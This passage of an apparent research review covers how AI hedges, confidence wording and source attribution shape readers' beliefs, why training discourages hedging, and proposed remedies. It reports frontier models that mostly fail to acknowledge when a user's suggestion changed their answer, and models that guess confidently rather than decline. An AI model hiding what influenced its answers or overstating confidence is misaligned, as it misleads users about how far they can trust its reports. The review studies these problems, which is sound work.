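| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reliably reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. Accuracy rose because people followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers. The AI was wrong half the time, so people could gain a lot by ignoring it, and those who never saw its answers were the most accurate.

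Comparisons within each group complicate this result. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a clear difference. In the first-person group, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, while impersonal ones didn't. One reading is that "I'm not sure" made people doubt the system as a whole, whereas "it's not clear" made them doubt the particular answer.

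For speculative claims, the second effect would usually be better, since the aim is for readers to doubt the forecast without doubting everything else the assistant tells them. But neither wording reports another person's uncertainty, as "The forecaster calls this a guess" does, and Kim and colleagues didn't test sentences of that kind.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence in them. Across the two main experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its possible responses.

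The study found two gaps between the models' confidence in their answers and readers' confidence in them. The calibration gap is that readers' estimates matched the answers' actual accuracy much less closely than the models' confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. The discrimination gap is that readers were worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models had higher confidence in the correct one about 75 to 78% of the time, compared with 59 to 60% for readers and 50% for guessing. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

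In the second experiment, the team varied both the wording and the length of the explanations. Readers were least confident when the explanation said "I am not sure", more confident when it said "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it said "I am sure". Their confidence also rose with length, from the shortest responses, which had about nine words and gave no reasons, to the long explanations, which had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. But readers of the long explanations were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

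Forecasts about AI often come with long arguments, and a model can write one for almost any date. If length has the same effect here, three paragraphs on why AI will outperform doctors by 2030 would make the date seem more credible than one sentence would, even if the extra text contained no evidence for the date. Wu and colleagues found something similar for detail, although their longer answers did add facts and sources.

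The steady rise from "not sure" to "sure" seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result for emphatic answers. Older figures in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) show the same rise. In that study, 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% on one that began "I am certain it's". These figures are rough, since "I'm pretty sure it's" got 52% and "I'm fairly sure it's" got 68%, though the phrases mean much the same. The apparent conflict may come from the studies' different questions. Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely the AI was to be right, on subjects about which most participants knew little. Wu and colleagues asked what people themselves believed after they had committed to a side, and someone can accept that a speaker is certain without changing sides.

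Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether faithful wording would help. When they kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the model had low confidence, both gaps narrowed. Faithful calibration would therefore probably help readers, although nobody in this experiment used a system that chose its wording this way. The participants' own answers didn't become more accurate, probably because they knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

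### The same degree of doubt in different languages

Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each person did this in both languages, so differences between the two languages can't be due to comparing different people.

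When an answer's opening expressed strong certainty, people relied on the answer 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so a Japanese "I think" may sound more like ordinary politeness than doubt. Models hedge more in Japanese, but readers' greater reliance on the answers cancels out the benefit.

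To estimate how often people rely on strongly worded answers that are wrong, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate at which people relied on strongly worded answers by the share of those answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English (0.663 × 0.113) and 11.7% in Japanese (0.789 × 0.149). These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions and the calculation assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers.

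In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked speakers of seven languages how confident an AI seemed in answers with different wordings. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest expressions of confidence higher than speakers of the other languages, and Japanese speakers rated the strongest ones lower. Each rating was a range, typically 22 to 29 percentage points wide, so even one reader seldom takes a hedge to mean an exact probability.

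Strong wording seemed less confident to Japanese readers in one study, while in the other they relied on it more. These results don't necessarily conflict, because people may rely on a speaker who seems modest if modesty is normal. The confidence ratings come from only seven to ten people per language, after the team excluded anyone who read strong wording as weak or weak wording as strong. GPT-5 mini wrote the expressions separately in each language, so some of the differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers.

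Even with these limits, the studies suggest that a translated forecast can keep its hedge but give readers a different impression of how certain it is. For example, translating the English "might" into its dictionary equivalent in Japanese may not convey the same degree of doubt.

### Named sources and links

Much less is known about attribution. The ideal experiment would show some readers "AI will outperform doctors by 2030" and others the same sentence with "according to the lab's chief executive" in front, then compare their beliefs. None of the studies described here did this. Wu and colleagues varied the number of sources, but every answer had at least one, and the answers with more sources also had more facts and statistics, so the effect of detail could come from the sources, the facts or the statistics.

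*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which access to sources could help people spot wrong answers, but citations could also raise trust even when they gave the claim little support. The behaviour of Kim and colleagues' participants hints at how such citations might raise trust. They said they had based 64 to 72% of their final answers on reading the linked sources, but they had clicked on a link in only 31 to 35% of cases. One participant explained that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, the answer was probably right.

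Biswas and Lin studied real conversations, mostly with ChatGPT and other well-known assistants, that users had shared or donated to research. In about 369,000 exchanges, the assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it. Software found that 31.9% of these answers invoked an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", while only 1.33% contained a web address. A check of a small sample suggested that a third of the apparent appeals to authority were false alarms, which would lower their share to about 21%. Some links may also be missing from the saved conversations. Even so, far more answers referred to a source than gave the user a way to find it.

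Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. They were more likely to do so when the answer invoked an authority, and more likely still when it contained a web address. The citations may not be the cause, because assistants may cite more on disputed subjects, where users would question the answer anyway, and the researchers could adjust only for broad topics such as "technical help". Users who said nothing may also have checked the claim elsewhere.

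Whether naming the source of a claim about AI raises or lowers readers' belief in it probably depends on the source. Naming a respected researcher could make a forecast more persuasive, while naming the company that sells the product could make it less so. Attribution would have worked in both cases, because it is meant to help readers judge a claim, not to lower their belief in it. A test that counted only drops in belief would miss the first case.

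### Beliefs about AI's future

The effect of hedging is the safest of these findings to extend to forecasts, because it appears across trivia, medicine and several languages. Its size is harder to predict. Wu and colleagues' participants shifted by an average of 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. A forecast resembles an opinion because nobody can look up the answer, but "AI will do most office work by 2035" is worded like a fact. People with weak initial beliefs also shifted more, and many people probably have no firm view on when AI will gain a given ability. Both points suggest that an unhedged forecast could be quite persuasive.

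The benefits of hedging are harder to establish for forecasts, which don't have correct answers yet. Kim and colleagues could show that hedges helped because they knew which answers were wrong, and Steyvers and colleagues needed correct answers to measure both gaps. A more workable standard for forecasts is to compare readers of the original with readers of the AI's version. If, to use invented figures, a report leaves readers thinking an event is 40% likely by 2035 and its summary leaves similar readers at 60%, the summary has changed what readers believe, whether or not the event happens.

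People can also ask more than one assistant, and models largely agree on a 10% risk of catastrophe. The experiments showed participants one AI answer per question, so they didn't measure how much more persuasive several matching answers would be.

The survey of the Harvard audience is the closest to a test using claims about AI's future, but the audience listened to human speakers, and nobody varied the hedges or attributions. The survey shows only that people's beliefs about AI can change within an evening.

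### When the belief outlasts the answer

All of these experiments measured belief within minutes of reading, and Wu and colleagues note that they don't know whether the changes last. A delay could matter a great deal for attribution. A week after reading an assistant's faithful report that a chief executive expects AI to outperform doctors by 2030, a person might remember the date and forget who gave it. None of the studies described here tested whether readers remember the source of an AI's claim.

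*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) discusses a related habit called the Google effect, in which people don't try to remember information they expect to find again with a search engine. Readers who can always ask an assistant again might likewise be less likely to remember who made a forecast. But the assistant's next answer may name someone else or no one.

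Guingrich and colleagues argue that people can hand over more than memory. They define belief offloading as using something outside oneself, such as an AI system, to form, maintain or revise a belief. Their paper is a conceptual argument and includes no measurements. It sets three conditions:

1. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI produced.
2. The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
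3. The belief persists and continues to guide the person in other situations.

Suppose a student asks an assistant whether AI will replace translators, reads that it will within five years, and drops a language degree. Two years later, the student still assumes that language skills are worthless and advises a younger sister on that basis. This case meets all three conditions. If the student had instead asked for the best arguments on each side and then decided, Guingrich and colleagues would call it delegation, because the assistant would have done the research and the student would have made the judgment.

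They also argue that offloading differs from ordinary testimony because an AI system generates or frames a claim instead of passing on somebody else's belief. That distinction is weaker for forecasts, which assistants often pass on from an identifiable person. But the distinction suggests another use for attribution. If the assistant names the consultant who made the prediction about translators, the student can ask whether the consultant is any good at predicting, instead of having only the assistant's word for it.

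Offloading needs a clearer definition before anyone could measure how common it is. Guingrich and colleagues first require all three conditions but later say that earlier stages may already qualify, so two researchers could classify the same case differently. Their main example is also odd. A newcomer to Cambridge takes an AI's advice to shop at Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and gradually comes to identify with its "posh" customers. That could as easily be a shopping habit as a belief, and a friend's recommendation might have had the same result.

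## Why training discourages hedging, and what has been tried

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, plain statements persuaded readers more than hedged ones, and the language model also wrote plain statements when nobody told it how sure to sound. Researchers have proposed two causes for this habit: the tests that developers use to compare models and the human ratings they use to train them. They have also tried several remedies, nearly all on questions with known answers.

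### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 10% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers this way. The tenth could give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but perhaps less than for a fair answer containing some falsehoods.

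They propose that each question state a confidence threshold $t$, and that a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so "I don't know" is better. At 80%, the result is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and answering pays.

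The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain that the tests cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise their models for these tests because the tests dominate the leaderboards. They didn't train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less.

Their argument is also about whether a model answers, not how it words the answer. A grader that accepts "1961" may well accept "probably 1961" too, in which case the hedge doesn't affect the score. Forecasts about AI have no answer key, so grading could affect them only through habits that models learn on other questions.

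### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, already penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. The firm also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. This rate varies widely between models. In late 2025, it was 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures don't show how often current models guess.

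A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, guesses on only 1% of such questions, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate also doesn't measure whether a model hedges its guesses. Gemini 3 Pro's rate would be 88% whether it hedged most of its wrong answers or none of them.

### Ratings that favour plain answers

In post-training, developers often have people choose between two answers. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the assistant learns to avoid hedging.

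In 2024, *Relying on the Unreliable* reported evidence that one openly available reward model penalized hedging. For questions about capital cities, the model gave plain openings such as "The answer is" an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human choices behind the model showed a much smaller difference, with hedges in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones. The model may have exaggerated a slight human preference, but the test was also unusual because it scored unfinished openings.

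*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones on complete answers. The study added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects. A sensible reward model would rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

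The team partly corrected this without retraining. They compared the reward models' internal activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, took the average difference as the "direction" that represents hedging, and removed it before the models scored the answers. The corrected models still tended to score plain wording higher on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, but they scored hedged wording higher where they had ranked a wrong answer first.

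These are open reward models, and the ones inside large companies may behave differently. A preference for unhedged wording doesn't depend on whether the question has an answer, so a reward model with this bias could favour "AI will do most office work by 2035" over the same sentence with "I'm not sure, but" in front, although nobody can yet say which version deserves the higher score. Neither study tested whether reward models also penalise attribution.

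### Training on hedged examples

The most direct remedy is to show a model examples of well-chosen hedges. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) began by paying people to rate how confident thousands of AI-written answers sounded. They used these ratings to build a small program that converts wording into a confidence score, rather than to train the assistant. The program costs almost nothing to run, whereas using GPT-5 for the same job cost about $3 for one test.

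The researchers asked the assistant, an open-weight model named Qwen3-8B, 200 questions ten times each and measured how much its answers varied. They sorted the results into five levels of confidence. GPT-5 and three other large models then wrote answers to match those levels, from a firm statement to a refusal, which gave 8,000 training examples. Finetuning the assistant needed only two consumer graphics cards.

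Both measures in the table are based on the wording of the answers. Calibration error is the average gap between expressed confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better. Discrimination is how often a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. NQ-Open contains questions people typed into Google, and SimpleQA contains obscure questions that its makers chose because GPT-4 got them wrong.

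| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Open, calibration error | NQ-Open, discrimination | SimpleQA, calibration error | SimpleQA, discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Untrained, but told to hedge when uncertain | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Finetuned | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The training clearly helped on ordinary search questions. On obscure ones, it hardly reduced the calibration error, and telling the untrained model to hedge worked better on both measures. Questions about AI's future are probably more like the obscure ones, since they also ask for something the model doesn't know.

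### Making a claim less specific

People who are unsure of a date sometimes give a decade instead of adding "probably". Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, built a method that broadens a language model's answers in the same way. They sampled 100 answers to each question from a small Llama model and had GPT-4o group them by meaning. Starting from the most common answer, GPT-4o added the most similar alternatives step by step, each time writing a claim broad enough to cover all the answers included so far.

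To decide where to stop, Jiang and colleagues used questions with known answers to find how many of the 100 samples a claim had to cover to be right as often as they required. On new questions of the same kind, the claims' accuracy stayed within the range the procedure guaranteed.

Generating a hundred samples per question takes a lot of compute, so they also finetuned a small model on the results to do the rewriting directly. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level of caution they show. For a less certain claim, that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, it reduced the date to "in the year 1994". When asked for still more certainty, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which gives a reader almost no information. The grading didn't penalise vagueness, so an answer can score higher on accuracy while becoming less useful.

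A broader claim is often a good way for a model to express doubt about its own forecast. If its repeated answers put the automation of office work in 2035, 2038 and 2041 (invented dates), "between the mid-2030s and the early 2040s" conveys more than "probably 2038". But the method uses known answers to decide how far to broaden a claim, so the guarantee wouldn't cover events that haven't happened. The method is also unsuitable when the model is reporting somebody else's forecast. Changing a forecaster's "by 2035" to "this century" misreports the forecaster, even though the new claim is more likely to be true.

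### Choosing a hedge from a rated list

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, keep the claim as it is and choose a hedge for it. The version that worked best has four steps:

1. The system asks the model the question 20 times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share in the largest group as the model's confidence.
2. It adjusts this confidence using questions with known answers. If a model is right only about half the time when its confidence is 80% (invented figures), the method lowers 80% to about 50%.
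3. It looks up the five hedges on a prepared list that best match the adjusted confidence, taking into account how much readers differ over each one.
4. Another model rewrites the answer using those hedges.

Across three sets of questions, this reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45 to 59%. When the researchers gave the rewriting model the adjusted confidence but let it pick its own hedges instead of using the list, the confidence its wording conveyed followed the intended level much less closely. That fits Liu and Cohan's finding that models use "likely" and "possibly" for nearly the same confidence.

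The readers in this study were three small language models, although the team checked their ratings against those that Tao and colleagues had collected from people. Yeh and colleagues also report gains in "faithfulness", which they define as how little a reader would be surprised on learning whether the answer was right. That definition is closer to calibration than to faithful calibration.

Unlike finetuning, this method has to sample 20 answers every time someone asks a question, which the researchers acknowledge takes significant computation. Its second step also needs known answers, like the method of Jiang and colleagues. An adjustment learned on one set of questions did help on the other two, so one could learn it from factual questions and apply it to forecasts. But all three sets have known answers, and a model's record on them may be a poor guide to how often its predictions about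 2040 will come true.

### Rewarding a match between wording and confidence

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) targeted faithful calibration directly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. In this study, the model wrote a confidence score beside each sentence, and the main part of the reward depended on how closely that score matched the model's intrinsic confidence. Smaller parts rewarded correct answers, ordinary calibration and the right format.

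The new element is a second prediction. The model also had to estimate what share of its confidence scores were close to its intrinsic confidence. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is this estimate and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the measured share, the accuracy of the self-assessment is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

For answers with above-average faithfulness, the training multiplied the credit for faithfulness by $1 + Z$. In an invented example, a model estimates that 80% of its scores match, but only 50% do. $Z$ is then 0.91 and the multiplier is 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect estimate and 1 for the worst possible one.

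After this training, a cheap second model turned the numbers into hedges. The table gives average faithfulness over ten sets of questions:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| With *MetaFaith*'s prompts | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the second prediction | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Reinforcement learning with it | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| The same, with numbers turned into hedges | 0.83 | 0.82 |

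GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with *MetaFaith*'s prompts. These scores are within the range of 0.5 to 0.7 that Yona and colleagues reported for leading models. The training used only 2,000 trivia questions, yet the improvement extended to mathematics and other subjects, and accuracy didn't fall.

A model that always writes "probably" can also earn a fairly high score, but Liu and colleagues show that the trained model's stated confidence followed its intrinsic confidence from the lowest levels to the highest, which wouldn't happen if it hedged indiscriminately.

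Of the four remedies, this one looks the most promising for forecasts. Its main reward compares a model only with itself, so developers could in principle apply it to questions that nobody can answer yet, though they would have to drop the smaller rewards for correctness. It also takes little compute after training, because it needs one answer and one rewrite instead of 20 samples. But it keeps the weaknesses of faithful calibration as a goal, since it would teach a model to sound certain of any prediction that it always repeats, and it does not address attribution.

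### Crediting the information that changed an answer

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) examines one kind of attribution, which is whether a model says so when supplied information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, determined its answer. If a model gave the suggested answer, the researchers asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They concluded that the suggestion had influenced the model if the same answer came back at most once, and that the model would have given that answer anyway if it came back three or four times.

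A model can then err in two opposite ways, by leaving out an influence that changed its answer or by crediting information that made no difference. Nine of eleven frontier models mostly made the first error, acknowledging the user's suggestion in only 1 to 31% of the cases where it changed the answer. GPT-5 mini made the second, crediting the suggestion in 71% of those cases but also in 65% of the cases where it made no difference. GPT-5.5 was in between, at 55% and 23%.

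To correct both errors, Zhou and colleagues had models end each answer with a line stating what they had relied on. They replaced that line with the true result of the removal test, left the rest of the answer alone, and finetuned the models on the corrected text. No human labelling was necessary, and the whole project took about 650 hours of graphics-processor time. These are the error rates for user suggestions, before and after training:

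| Model | Hid an influence | Credited a suggestion that made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

All four models improved overall, though two became somewhat more likely to give undeserved credit. The results depended heavily on which part of the output was trained. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influences in its intermediate reasoning, it often did so there, but its final answers were no better than chance at showing whether a suggestion had mattered.

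The skill also depended on variety in the training data. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting the results of a search tool. Training on four types of information helped with some new types, but barely helped with notes in the developer's instructions. The tests used short factual questions and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method works for long answers about AI risk that draw on many pages.

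Suppose a user writes, "I read that AI will do most office work by 2035. When do you think it will happen?" and the assistant answers 2035. A model trained this way could add that it would not have given that date without the user's remark, so the reader would know that the answer isn't independent support for the forecast. But the method covers only information in the conversation. If the model picked up 2035 from an executive's interview during pre-training, there would be nothing in the conversation to remove, and the model would end its answer by saying that it had relied on no source.

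The removal test also sets a different standard from ordinary attribution. If a supplied article names a forecaster, but the model would have given the same date without the article, the correct closing line is again "none", even though a faithful account of the article would have to name the forecaster. A developer who wanted a model to meet both standards would have to train it for each.

### What developers ask of their models

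In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise give the last three the same score, and the reward models that Fein and colleagues examined score confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Training with such tests or reward models works against OpenAI's ranking. Under the Model Spec, models should also describe the significant views on contested subjects fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its support.

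In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is, and to offer balanced information on questions that are really in dispute. Anthropic also warns against needless caveats and against false balance where the evidence is clear.

Compliance with rules like these is hard to check on speculative subjects. *SpecEval* tests whether models follow them, but a model's answer about AI controlling humans could match *SpecEval*'s sample of a good answer and still present one camp's forecast as the model's own.

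### The case against more hedging

Hedges can lead readers to ignore good answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* describes a trivia game in which 25 players decided whether to rely on an AI's answers. The AI hedged a few of its early right answers with phrases such as "I'm not certain, but maybe", and the players' choices were correct only 66% of the time in those rounds. Another 25 players saw confident wrong answers instead, and their choices in the affected rounds were correct 76% of the time. Needless doubt therefore did more immediate harm than false confidence, but the harm from doubt passed sooner. Once the AI's wording became reliable, the first group's choices were correct 98% of the time and the second group's only 86%.

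Hedging can also become a habit that carries no information. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and writes "probably" every time (invented figures). If readers take "probably" to mean about 70%, the model is perfectly calibrated, but the word doesn't help them find the 30 wrong answers. An earlier finetuning method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison had a milder version of this problem. It taught models to hedge with fixed templates, and the same phrases kept recurring, especially in long answers. Human judges preferred the newer method's hedges at least 95% of the time on each of four criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness.

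In writing about AI, such a habit is most likely to obscure the facts that surround a forecast. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. The risk itself is deeply uncertain, but anyone can look up the survey result. "Researchers may have estimated a risk of around 5%" could leave a reader unsure whether the survey found this at all. "In a 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5%" needs no hedge, because "survey" and "estimate" already make clear what kind of claim it is.
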